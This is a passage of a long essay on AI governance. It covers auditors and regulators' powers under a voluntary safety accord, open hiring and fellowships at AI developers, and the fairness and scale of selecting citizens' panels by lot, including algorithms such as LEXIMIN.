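On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that initially had no deadlines. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

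Each company hires its own auditor, and almost anyone might qualify. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its safety controls to judge whether they work, or agree on a scope that leaves out the worst risks. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

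Auditors need no set qualifications, so no rule stops a new firm from competing, but a developer that can choose freely has a reason to prefer a lenient auditor or one it already knows. Under OpenAI's proposal, the US centre would certify assessors and give grants to new ones. An unknown organisation could then take a public test instead of waiting for an invitation, which is closer to open competition, though the developer could still choose among those that passed.

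### What regulators and inspectors can decide

If a new model turns out to be unusually good at helping hackers, the developer's chief executive can delay it, limit who may use it or release it anyway, but the people who inspect the model usually can't make those decisions.

| Role | How people get it | What they can do about a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Tester at the US centre | Advertised post, US citizens only | Test it if the developer agrees, then report |
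| Researcher at the UK institute | Advertised post, almost any nationality | Test it by agreement, then advise the developer and ministers |
| Specialist at the EU AI Office | Advertised post, normally EU citizens only | Examine it and recommend action that the Commission can order |
| Embedded evaluator | Job at an organisation the developer has admitted | Inspect it and publish findings within agreed terms |
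| Developer's chief executive | Founding the company, or selection by its board | Release, restrict, delay or withdraw it |

The US centre is weak even as an adviser. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to submit the most capable models to the centre before release. But under its plan the centre could only recommend changes, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI has an obvious interest in keeping the final decision. But its argument that the centre needs time to build expertise before taking on more is hard to dispute, since the centre has no permanent head.

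The EU AI Office has much stronger powers behind it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A specialist who finds a serious fault can therefore start a process that could lead to a binding order, although more senior people decide whether to issue it.

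In the United States, the strongest powers over developers are closer to the president. Anthropic's models went offline in June 2026 during a dispute with the White House, which Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes to personality clashes. In October, the president put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). Clayton is a lawyer who once chaired the US securities regulator. The centre's staff have begun reporting informally to the White House. Some critics fear this will let politics or industry soften their findings. Others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

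Nobody competes openly for Clayton's position, but American voters have some influence over it because they elect the president who fills it. They have no such influence over a developer's chief executive. Secrecy weakens the voters' influence, though, because they can hardly hold a president responsible for a decision they never learn about. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects that the order leaves the most serious judgments about powerful AI to a classified process at an intelligence agency, without the published criteria or reviewable records that are usual for drugs and cars.

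## How far can open hiring widen access?

Open hiring means advertising roles publicly and judging applicants on tested ability, without requiring degrees, referrals or connections. It can do little to widen access to posts that a president or founder fills personally. It could widen access more through technical jobs at AI developers, because some of the people who get them later gain a say over what a model is allowed to do.

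An employer can open its hiring at several points, and each change helps different people.

| Change | Whom it helps | Who still loses out |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising every post | People whom nobody at the company knows | Anyone who hears too late or lacks the listed requirements |
| Dropping degree requirements | People who taught themselves | Self-taught people whom managers still pass over |
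| Testing applicants on real work | Skilled people with a dull résumé | People who never had a chance to learn the skill |
| Ignoring referrals | People without contacts in the field | People without the experience that contacts helped others get |
| Paying people while they train | People who cannot afford months without pay | Everyone the training programme rejects |
| Providing free computing | People without access to chips | People with nobody to teach them how to use the chips |

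### Advertisements and degrees

Advertisements for training programmes are easy to miss. In *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, Larkin (2026) lists routes into the field for people outside the usual networks and warns that most programmes accept applications only briefly, once or twice a year. Companies also seek out candidates themselves. According to Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process*, the company uses Claude to identify people to approach but does not let it decide whom to hire.

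Some leading developers no longer require a degree, but their job advertisements can still put off people without one. Anthropic says on its careers page that it cares about "what you can do, not where you learned to do it". Yet *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, its advertisement for a job developing new models, lists a master's degree or doctorate first among the qualifications. Near the end, the advertisement requires only a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience and encourages people to apply even if they do not meet every qualification, but someone who never went to college might well have stopped reading by then.

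*Skills-Based Hiring*, a 2024 report by the Burning Glass Institute and Harvard Business School, is the best-known study of what happens when employers drop degree requirements. It compared the people hired into about 11,300 roles at large American firms before and after the requirement was removed. The share of hires without a bachelor's degree rose by about 3.5 percentage points. Because few roles had dropped the requirement, the report estimated that the reform affected fewer than 1 in 700 hires nationwide. About 45% of the firms did not meaningfully change whom they hired. This comparison cannot rule out other causes of the rise, such as a shortage of graduates, but those would probably make the true effect even smaller.

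Managers may go on preferring graduates, and people without degrees may not apply. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, reports in *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* that about 2% of applicants had not been to college in each of four rounds before summer 2026. In the summer 2026 round the figure rounded to zero, although the data for that round seem to leave out about a quarter of applicants. If 2,000 people apply and only 40 of them never went to college, even a fair selection will produce very few fellows without a degree.

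### Tests and references

A work test lets someone show ability that a résumé would hide, but critics worry that tests also reproduce unequal schooling. *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (2008), by the economists David Autor and David Scarborough, studied a retail chain that introduced a computerised test at its 1,363 stores at different times over about a year. This let them compare stores that had the test with stores that did not have it yet. New staff typically stayed about 10% longer under the test. Minority applicants scored lower on average, but the stores hired as many of them as before. The likely explanation is that managers' informal judgments had already put these applicants at a similar disadvantage, so the test helped mainly by picking better workers within each group. However, the test did not make the workforce more diverse, and shop work is very different from AI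 research.

The evidence on coding tests in AI safety is less encouraging. MATS (2026) analyzed several rounds of its own selection and found that scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in. A randomly chosen admitted applicant outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. But in three rounds, fellows' scores had almost no relationship to their mentors' ratings of them. MATS recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

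That result may make the test look worse than it is, because mentors rate only the people who got in, most of whom did well on the test. Height is a poor guide to who scores most among professional basketball players, but it still matters for becoming one. Even so, everything in the applications together explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the round. Programmes this selective must therefore turn away many people who would have done as well as those they accept.

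Tests also take time. yeedrag (2025) reports in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* that one application to MATS took 22 hours, 13 of them on questions from particular mentors, and did not lead to a place. A student with a free week can do this for five programmes, but a parent with a full-time job probably cannot.

Referrals are harder to remove than degree requirements because they often return as references. MATS asks applicants for two references. Those from people at AI safety organisations helped applicants more than any other kind, and the MATS analysis recommends pointing them out to reviewers. Doing so might improve selection a little, but it would also reward applicants for already knowing someone in the field. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship also requires references, although it puts ability ahead of credentials.

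Contacts can matter even after a decision. SPAR, a part-time research programme, rejected yeedrag from every project. Two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag were surprised and got in touch, which revealed a misunderstanding about how the selection worked. yeedrag then got a place, but an applicant whom no mentor contacted would have stayed rejected.

### Paid places for beginners

Companies have a reason to train too few beginners. If a company takes a chance on an unknown person who turns out to be excellent, its rivals can see this and make that person an offer. For *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014), the economist Amanda Pallais hired 952 randomly chosen workers on an online marketplace for a short data-entry job and then posted public reviews of their work. These workers went on to find more work and earn more than similar applicants she had not hired. Beginners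 had been missing out on work partly because employers did not know how good they were.

Fellowships and residencies offer such a first chance in AI, and they pay, unlike the independent research that Anthropic encourages applicants to do. The main programmes publish different facts. The MATS application figures below come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, and those for Anthropic's fellowship come from a forum post, *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*. The number of OpenAI residents comes from Lazarus (2025), *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up*.

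| Programme | Applicants and places | Pay | What participants did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 2,203 applicants and 126 offers in summer 2026 (5.7%) | $19,200 for about 12 weeks in summer 2027, plus housing and food | 75% of those from before 2026 work in the field |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Over 2,000 applications and 32 fellows in autumn 2025 (at most 1.6%) | Stipend, plus about $15,000 a month for computing | Over 35% joined Anthropic |
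| OpenAI Residency | About 30 residents a year; applicants not published | $18,300 a month for six months | Nearly all who did well had full-time offers, as of 2025 |
| Astra Fellowship | Not published | $8,400 a month | Over 80% of the first group work in AI safety |

None of the first three programmes requires a doctorate. Anthropic does not expect its fellows to have published papers or worked in machine learning. OpenAI started its residency in 2022 partly to avoid what it called an "echo chamber" of people trained in the same subject, and the residency has no formal education requirement. But OpenAI's *Residency 2026* requires applicants to be extremely good programmers and very comfortable with advanced mathematics, and Lazarus reports that the technical standard is the same as for permanent staff. The 2026 advertisement is also more cautious about jobs after the residency, and says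 only that OpenAI may consider some residents for full-time roles.

Open programs turn away most applicants. If Anthropic's figures hold for the autumn 2025 group, 2,000 applications produced 32 fellows and about 11 employees, or about one job per 180 applications. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. Publicity lets more people apply, but each has a smaller chance unless the number of places grows as quickly.

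MATS also pays for travel and, where needed, a visa, which deals with two barriers for people from abroad. Other programmes leave these barriers in place. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, a four-month post for experts in subjects such as philosophy and law, is open only to people who already have the right to work in the United States. It also requires a doctorate or equivalent research experience.

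The most open programme by far is Claude Corps, which does not require a degree and will pay 1,000 people $85,000 each for a year (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic is spending $150M to embed 1,000 AI fellows inside nonprofits*). Its fellows learn to use Claude and then help charities with it. Their official employer is CodePath, a partner organisation (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Corps*). This may be a good job, but it is much further from decisions about the model than a research fellowship with 32 places.

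### Free computing

Experience with very large training runs is the hardest thing for an outsider to get. Governments have tried to help by providing access to computers. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and teachers computing time that agencies and companies contribute. Users generally need to belong to an American institution, so the pilot helps a professor at a small college more than a self-taught programmer. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 advanced chips, in 2025.

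Training a model across a few hundred of those chips is useful practice, but still far from the work of a leading developer. The data centre that xAI opened in Memphis in 2024 started with about 100,000 chips, roughly 18 times Isambard-AI's total, and many projects share Isambard-AI's chips.

Private support is smaller still. An Anthropic fellow gets about $60,000 of computing over four months, roughly 1% of DeepSeek's estimate of the cost of V3's final training run. That is enough to run useful experiments on existing models, which is what most fellows do.

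OpenAI gives academics free use of its models. By August 2026 it had received more than 13,000 applications, covering up to 65,000 people, for the first 10,000 places, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). It chose among eligible applicants by lottery. According to OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, the company announced in November that it would award the next 50,000 grants to whoever applied first. This favours people who hear early and can apply at once. Under either method, recipients learn to use a finished model but not to train one.

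### Fishkin's bottlenecks

In *Bottlenecks* (2014), the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin argues that debates about equal opportunity pay too much attention to whether each contest is fair and too little to how many contests there are. He defines a bottleneck as a narrow place that people must pass through to reach a wide range of opportunities. He imagines a society where a single test at age 16 decides who may enter any desirable career. Better schools would help more children prepare for the test, but everyone's future would still depend on it. Fishkin would both help people through the bottleneck and create ways around it.

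He judges how serious a bottleneck is by how strict it is and how many opportunities lie beyond it. Experience at a leading AI developer is a fairly serious bottleneck by this measure, because it helps people get research jobs at rival developers, raise money for a new company and qualify for technical posts at government testing bodies. It is not completely strict, since some people do each of these things without it.

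Fellowships are meant to be a way around this bottleneck, but they could become another one. *Roadmap through AI safety programs* advises beginners to take short courses, then do unpaid part-time research, and only then apply to the paid full-time fellowships. It estimates, from anecdotes, that the typical person admitted to one of these fellowships already has a lead-author paper at a top conference or something equivalent. A programme that doesn't require publications can therefore still end up choosing people who have them.

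Fellows value the credential as well as the training. When MATS asked former fellows in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Those who replied were probably the more successful ones. But if having a fellowship on a résumé helps nearly as much as the training, people who don't get a place fall further behind.

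Fishkin's theory suggests that programmes should select applicants in different ways from one another. Suppose five fellowships each accept 5% of applicants, and all use a timed coding test. Someone who is bad at timed tests but good at research has almost no chance at any of them. If one fellowship looked at past projects, another at a research proposal and so on, and the person had an independent 5% chance at each, the chance of at least one offer would be about 23%. The number of places would stay the same, but fewer people would be rejected everywhere for the same reason.

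Some bottlenecks exist for good reasons, such as a requirement that anyone supervising a training run that costs millions of dollars be able to program. Fishkin accepts that some requirements are justified, and his theory then recommends giving more people a chance to meet them. A harder problem is that the theory is mainly about access to a wide range of good lives. A talented programmer whom every AI developer rejects can still have an excellent career elsewhere, so on Fishkin's view a teenager who cannot afford college probably has the stronger complaint.

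However, part of Fishkin's theory does bear directly on control. He wants many separate authorities to decide who gets opportunities, so that no small group can close every route. Even very fair hiring at five developers would leave control with those five. Meeting Fishkin's condition would require more organisations to have enough chips to train advanced models themselves, which is a much bigger change than revising hiring practices.

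### If AI does the beginners' work

AI systems now do a growing share of coding and research, which could help outsiders. A physicist with a good idea for an experiment, who once needed months to learn the programming, may need only days with an AI agent to write and run the code. In autumn 2026, Anthropic opened a residency for professors, technical founders and senior engineers that required no background in machine learning. The company explained that as models improve, research depends more on setting an agenda and judging what is worth doing.

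But people with those abilities have usually had long careers. The residency pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year and is for people who have already led ambitious technical work. It makes AI research more open to a 50-year-old physics professor, but doesn't help a 22-year-old who would once have started by fixing bugs and running other people's experiments. Many of today's senior researchers learned to judge what is worth doing by starting with that kind of work.

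Payroll data gave an early sign that AI might reduce employment among beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, published in August 2025 by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records covering millions of American workers. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, even after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Among software developers of that age, it had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen in this way. The study can't prove that AI was the cause, and it predates the much more capable agents of 2026.

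Junior jobs can become scarcer even if overall demand for engineers does not fall. In June 2026, SignalFire described technology companies as leaner and flatter than before, with engineers more in demand. Junior jobs could still be falling if companies want experienced people who can direct AI agents and check their work.

The number of junior jobs at AI developers also depends on how much research the companies want to do. If AI halves the number of beginners each project needs, but lowers research costs enough that a company runs twice as many projects, the company will hire as many beginners as before. A company could also keep training posts that no longer pay for themselves, as hospitals do for new doctors. It would have to treat them as an investment in future senior staff, even though some would leave for a rival.

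### From a job to a say

Even successful applicants usually start with little control over advanced AI. OpenAI's safety fellows have no access to the company's internal systems. Anthropic's fellows choose among projects that mentors propose and help shape them. Fellows can still influence how models behave. One at Anthropic developed a way to respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic, rather than the fellow, decided to adopt the method, and made it a key part of the protections for some of its models.

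Open hiring could eventually change who makes such decisions, though only slowly. Suppose ten people at a developer decide what its models may do, and each year the company replaces one of them with someone promoted from its technical staff. Open hiring immediately doubles the share of that staff who come from outside the usual universities and employers, from 10% to 20%. If everyone on the staff has the same chance of promotion, after ten years two of the ten decision-makers will, on average, be from this group, instead of one. The millions of people who use the models will have no more power to overrule or remove those two than the other eight.

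## How does selection by lot work, and are the chances equal?

Sortition fills a position or a panel by random selection, so it could give all adults the same chance, whereas open hiring selects people for their ability and leaves most applicants with little chance of a job. In practice, volunteers for the same panel often have very different chances of selection, because some groups volunteer more than others and organisers have to correct for this. In a large country, even an equal chance of a seat is tiny.

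### Lots in Athens

In the fifth and fourth centuries BC, Athens filled most of its public offices by lot. Zakaras explains in *Lot and Democratic Representation* that Athenians held elections mainly for generals and financial administrators, whose work needed expertise, and expected the winners to come mostly from the elite. Aristotle wrote that people thought it democratic to appoint magistrates by lot and oligarchical to elect them. But some oligarchies also drew lots for office, and Greeks used lots to divide inheritances, land in new colonies and meat from sacrifices, according to Malkin and Blok's *Drawing Lots*.

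The Athenian Council had 500 members, who served for a year and could serve at most twice. Athens had roughly 30,000 adult male citizens in the fourth century. Over 50 years the Council had 25,000 places, nearly one for every citizen alive at any one time, so each citizen had a reasonable chance of serving. Women, enslaved people and foreigners were excluded. Montesquieu later praised selection by lot because it offends nobody and leaves each citizen a reasonable hope of serving the country.

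Citizens who never served on the Council also had power, because the Council prepared business for an assembly where any citizen could speak and vote. Owen and Smith (2018) point out in *Sortition, Rotation, and Mandate* that selection by lot has typically come with regular rotation, short terms and limited mandates. They doubt that a legislature chosen by lot would achieve political equality without these.

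### From 10,000 invitations to 100 seats

Today, the main use of sortition in politics is to fill citizens' assemblies. Most of these advise policymakers and do not replace a legislature, according to *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*. Organisers usually fill the seats in three steps:

1. They send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen residents.
2. People who accept join a pool of volunteers and report their age, sex, region, education and any other features that matter for the topic.
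3. A computer program draws the panel at random from the pool, subject to quotas. A 40-person panel might need between 19 and 21 women, for example.

German municipalities keep their own population registers, so organisers there have to choose towns before they can choose people to invite. In *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025), Gölz, Maly and colleagues use data from Germany's assembly on nutrition to test ways of choosing towns without having to contact too many.

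Typically, only 2% to 5% of people invited to join a citizens’ assembly accept, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021). Those who accept are more likely than others to have been to college, so without quotas, a panel drawn from them would contain too many college-educated people.

Some groups volunteer more than others, and quotas correct for this by giving volunteers different chances of selection. Suppose 40% of adults have degrees, and organisers invite 10,000 people to fill 100 seats. Graduates are much more likely to volunteer, so 300 of the 400 volunteers have degrees. The quotas reserve only 40 seats for them, leaving 60 for the other 100 volunteers.

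| | Invited | Volunteers | Seats | Chance for a volunteer | Chance for a person invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 4,000 | 300 | 40 | 13% | 1% |
| Everyone else | 6,000 | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1% |

Whether the chances are equal depends on who is compared. Among volunteers, people without a degree are four and a half times as likely to get a seat as people with one. But the average chance across everyone invited is 1% in both groups, because the quotas offset the difference in how many people volunteer.

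Each comparison has some merit. A keen graduate can fairly complain that other people's reluctance to serve has reduced her chance. But some people may decline because they have children to look after or a job they cannot leave for several weekends, rather than because they are reluctant. Without quotas, their whole group would lose seats as a result.

Equal averages for groups can also hide large differences between individuals. In *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020), Flanigan and three colleagues estimated people's overall chances of getting from the general population onto a panel. Under a selection method then in common use, these chances ranged from less than half to 1.3 times what they would be if everyone's chances were equal.

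### Algorithms for a fairer draw

Real assemblies have quotas for several features at once, which makes the final draw much harder. An older woman who has a degree and lives in the capital might belong to four groups with too many volunteers. Early selection programs added people one at a time, using rules meant to avoid choices that would make the quotas impossible to meet later. They usually found a valid panel but did not control each volunteer's chance of being on it.

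Flanigan and colleagues wrote a program that first works out a fair lottery over whole panels, then draws one. Listing every valid panel would take far too long, so the program starts with a few and finds the fairest lottery over those. It then adds panels that make the lottery fairer, one at a time, until no other panel would help. The version they released, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as the quotas allow, then the next lowest, and so on.

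A very small panel shows what this achieves. Two seats must go to one woman and one man, and to one graduate and one non-graduate. There are six volunteers:

- Ann and Beth are women with degrees.
- Carl and Dan are men without degrees.
- Eve is a woman without a degree.
- Frank is a man with a degree.

Suppose a panel of two is drawn from six people. Ann or Beth can serve with Carl or Dan, which allows four panels, and Eve and Frank can serve only with each other, which allows a fifth. If all five panels are equally likely, Eve and Frank each have a 20% chance of serving and the others each have 40%. The LEXIMIN algorithm would give Eve and Frank's panel a one-third chance and divide the remaining probability among the other panels so that all six people have the same one-third chance.

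Real pools rarely allow perfect equality, but LEXIMIN still raised the lowest chances considerably. Flanigan and colleagues used data from ten real panels to compare it with LEGACY, the program previously used by the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies. In the largest pool, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so an equal chance would have been 6.4%. LEGACY gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%. In a typical pool, LEGACY gave nearly half the volunteers a lower chance than anyone had under LEXIMIN.

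LEXIMIN has a weakness, however, because volunteers report their own features. If the quotas require young men without degrees and hardly any volunteer, someone who falsely claims to be one may become certain of a seat. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a different target, called Goldilocks, which penalises very high chances as well as very low ones. In its main version, the program makes this sum as small as possible:

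highest chance ÷ average chance + average chance ÷ lowest chance

If everyone has the same chance, the sum is 2. In the example with 400 volunteers, it is 60/25 + 25/13.3, or about 4.3.

LEXIMIN and Goldilocks can also reach their targets with only a few panels. In the six-person example, three panels would be enough: Ann with Carl, Beth with Dan, and Eve with Frank. Everyone would have a one-third chance, but Ann could never serve with Dan. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) therefore introduces MaxEntropy, a program that makes every valid panel equally likely. It produces panels with a wider mix of people, such as more combinations of age, region and education, but gives less weight to individual chances. The paper compares all four programs on 47 real lotteries.

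| Program | What it aims for | Lowest chance, on average | Highest chance, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEGACY | Any panel that meets the quotas | 2.1% | 87.6% |
| LEXIMIN | The highest possible minimum | 8.0% | 97.5% |
| Goldilocks | No very low or very high chances | 7.7% | 95.8% |
| MaxEntropy | Every valid panel equally likely | 3.4% | 90.9% |

In at least half of these lotteries, some volunteer was certain or almost certain to get a seat whichever program the organisers used. Better software can remove avoidable inequality, but it can't make chances equal when filling a quota takes nearly every volunteer of a certain kind. Sending more invitations would help more than better software, and so would paying people or providing childcare so that a wider range of them could accept.

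De Azevedo and Gölz also built a version that spreads the probability over many more panels while keeping each person's chance under LEXIMIN as far as possible. In the small example, it would give Eve and Frank's panel a one-third chance and each of the other four panels a one-sixth chance. Ann could then serve with either man, and everyone would still have a one-third chance.

These programs are widely used. Organisers drew 1,071 assemblies on a free website called Panelot in 2024 and 2025, according to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026). The public can check some of the draws. For an assembly in Michigan, organisers turned LEXIMIN's lottery into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and drew the three digits of the winning panel's number live with lottery machines. Volunteers could look up how many of the panels they were on, so someone on 80 of them knew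 she had an 8% chance of being chosen.

### How small the chances are

These percentages apply only to people who have accepted an invitation. In a country of 50 million adults, 10,000 invitations reach 1 adult in 5,000. If 400 of those invited volunteer for 100 seats, each volunteer has on average a 1 in 4 chance. An adult who would accept if asked therefore has a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting a seat.

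If the country held four such assemblies a year for 50 years, or 200 in an adult lifetime, the same willing adult would have about a 1% chance of ever serving. With the quotas in the earlier example, the chance would be about 0.5% for a graduate and 2.4% for someone without a degree.

A governing board has far fewer seats. If a country with 50 million adults drew a nine-seat board from all of them every three years, it would fill 150 seats in 50 years, or one for about every 333,000 adults. Even if only 4% of adults were willing to serve, each of them would have about a 1 in 13,000 chance of being drawn in that time.

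The philosopher Alexander Guerrero proposes using lots on a much larger scale, by replacing elected legislatures with many randomly selected ones, each responsible for a single issue. Members would serve for three years, with a third replaced every year, as *Ensuring Fair Value* describes. The table assumes 20 such legislatures with 300 members each.

| What the lot fills | Seats in 50 years | Population | People per seat |
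|---|---|---|---|
| Athenian Council | 25,000 | 30,000 citizens | 1.2 |
| 20 single-issue legislatures | 100,000 | 50 million adults | 500 |
| 200 citizens' assemblies | 20,000 | 50 million adults | 2,500 |
| One nine-seat board | 150 | 50 million adults | 333,333 |

To give each of the 50 million adults even a 50% chance of serving once, the country would have to fill about 500,000 seats a year. Jury service and local panels might come close to that. A few powerful national boards could never provide that many seats, so they could not give citizens of a large modern country the reasonable hope of serving that Montesquieu described and Athens could offer.

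### Are lots more equal than elections?

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh thinks elections are unequal even when they are free and well run. Voters may reject a candidate because she is a woman or black, or prefer one who is rich, famous or good-looking, and they are not accountable for these choices. Preventing them from choosing this way would make the election unfree. Selection by lot cannot discriminate in this way. In *Representation, Bicameralism, Political Equality, and Sortition* (2020), however, he accepts that elections, unlike lots, let people act politically and hold representatives to account, so he would keep Canada's elected chamber but fill its Senate by lot.

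Annabelle Lever, a political philosopher, replies that this argument misunderstands merit, voting and representation. Charisma can be a qualification for someone who has to persuade others to do difficult things. Voters may also have good reason to care about a candidate's sex or race, for instance if people like them have been ignored by a legislature full of prosperous white men. Abizadeh would use features such as sex and age to make a randomly selected chamber resemble the population, so it is hard to see why voters should have to ignore such features.

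Lever also doubts that prejudice decides many elections, because most people vote mainly for a party, and a party can choose its candidates to give members of disadvantaged groups a better chance. This weakens the claim that free elections *must* be unequal. Actual elections may still be unequal, because a party can also keep people off the ballot.

Abizadeh expects a random chamber to act in people's interests without the threat of an election, because its members resemble the public. Lever answers that people who look like us, or have had similar experiences, are not always people we trust. Elections let voters look for a candidate whose judgment they trust, which selection by lot doesn't allow.

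She argues that quotas violate equality if it means the same chance for every individual, but that equal chances were never the goal if it means a chamber that mirrors the population. She adds that a purely random draw can by chance produce an unbalanced panel, with few women or none, so organisers cannot assume that a panel is unrepresentative because people were unwilling to serve.

Luck affects the make-up of a small board much more than that of a large group. When organisers invite 10,000 people at random, the share of graduates among them will nearly always be within one percentage point of the share in the population, so luck would not explain why 75% of the volunteers were graduates. If half the population are women, a nine-seat board drawn without quotas has about a 9% chance of including two or fewer women, while a 100-seat assembly drawn the same way has about a 3% chance of including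 40 or fewer.

Lever is right, however, that nobody can fully have both kinds of equality. Getting a representative panel requires giving up some individual equality, which I think is usually a good trade. But defenders of lots can then no longer use their simplest argument, that everyone has exactly the same chance.

A panel of nine also cannot proportionally represent a group that makes up 3% of the population, because the group's share is less than one seat. A permanent assembly can represent such groups better by giving them seats on some panels and not others. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) develops this approach.

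### Influence after the draw

In *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, Landa and Pevnick (2020) grant for the sake of argument that the lottery is perfectly fair, but deny that a political system built on it would be more equal than one built on elections. Rich groups could still pay to shape public opinion, including the opinions of whoever won a seat. They could also offer members well-paid jobs afterwards. An elected politician who openly serves such a group may lose the next election, but members chosen by lot know they will leave office however they behave.

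Punishing members who abuse their office, as Athens did, might discourage bribery. But Landa and Pevnick think it would also discourage people from serving, and that those who still accepted might be unusually bold or fond of attention, a bias that quotas for age and sex would not correct. They add that the good behaviour of today's assemblies is weak evidence of how more powerful ones would behave, because lobbyists have little reason to influence a panel that only gives advice.

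No country has replaced its elections with lots, so this argument rests on predictions about incentives. A ban on taking jobs from affected companies might work better than Landa and Pevnick expect, and lobbyists would struggle to cultivate members whom nobody could identify in advance. But the danger would be greater for a nine-seat board, where five people form a majority, than for an assembly of 100. In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, Bagg proposes using randomly selected citizens to oversee officials, because open-ended work such as writing laws gives elites more room to manipulate the citizens.

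Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati make a more basic objection in their 2024 book *The Lottocratic Mentality*. They argue that a lot gives people an equal probability of getting to "exercise unilateral power over others" (quoted in Pénigaud de Mourgues, *The Oasis and the Mirage: Lottocracy as a Test for Democratic Theory*). In an election, millions of people exercise power together by choosing between parties and programmes, whereas after a lot a few people decide and the rest have to accept it. Lachlan Umbers likewise thinks that rule by lot conflicts with social equality, and he doubts that it would produce better government.

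Pénigaud de Mourgues, who observed two French citizens' assemblies, thinks Lafont and Urbinati are unfair to their opponents. He argues that an assembly chosen by lot would probably have to explain itself to the public to win consent, since it has no other claim to rule. That seems likely while the assembly needs someone else's approval, but if its decisions were final, it could choose not to explain itself.

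Selection by lot also fails Kolodny's test that equal influence must continue over time, because other people cannot direct or remove the members after the draw. An assembly that proposes laws for the public to vote on would avoid this problem, because everyone would have an equal vote on the result.

Defenders of lots reply that officials have more power than other people under any system. They care about how people relate to those officials, and they think lots do better than elections in this respect. In an election, voters decide that one person is better suited to rule than another, and the winner may come to seem superior. Someone chosen by lot has no such claim. Everyone had the same opportunity to rule, and since anyone might be chosen next, society has a reason to educate all its members for the job.

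The argument about education holds up fairly well even when the chances are tiny. An individual has little reason to prepare for a job they have a 1 in 333,333 chance of getting, but the country knows that nine people will get it and cannot know which nine.

### What a tiny chance does for people who miss out

An equal chance, however small, shows that no law or employer has classed anyone as unfit to hold power. People who aren't chosen don't have to conclude that they were less able or less liked than the winner. This is an advantage of selection by lot over a fair competition, whose losers may blame themselves.

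Selection by lot can also help people who aren't chosen, because it changes who holds power. If a third of the population rent their homes, about a third of a well-drawn panel will too, and they can explain how a rule would affect tenants. This benefit barely depends on each person's chance of being chosen. A random panel of 100 represents 50 million people about as well as it represents 50,000, although each person's chance of serving is a thousand times smaller in the larger population.

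A chance of being selected does not give people influence over what the panel decides. Suppose a country with a nine-seat board doubles in population. Each person's chance of a seat halves, but the board has as much power over each of them as before. If an equal chance made people the board's equals, then either they would now be less equal to it or the size of the chance would not matter. If the size does not matter, a one-in-a-billion chance of becoming an absolute ruler would make everyone the ruler's equal, which is very hard to believe.

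The political theorist Claudio López-Guerra has suggested giving the vote only to a small random sample of citizens, after preparing them for it. *On Two Anti-Democratic Uses of Sortition* objects that this is incompatible with rule by a people who all take part as equals. If 50,000 of 50 million adults got to vote, everyone would have the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being chosen, but 49,950,000 people would lose something that they can all have at once. Most of them would surely want their votes back, even if the draw had been fair.

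## What could randomly selected citizens control at AI developers and regulators?

Randomly selected citizens have already discussed AI for companies, a university and a county government, but mainly as advisers. Several proposals would let them make binding rules. How much power they should have depends on the decision, since asking 100 people how much risk they would accept from a new AI model is very different from asking them to measure that risk.

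### Panels so far
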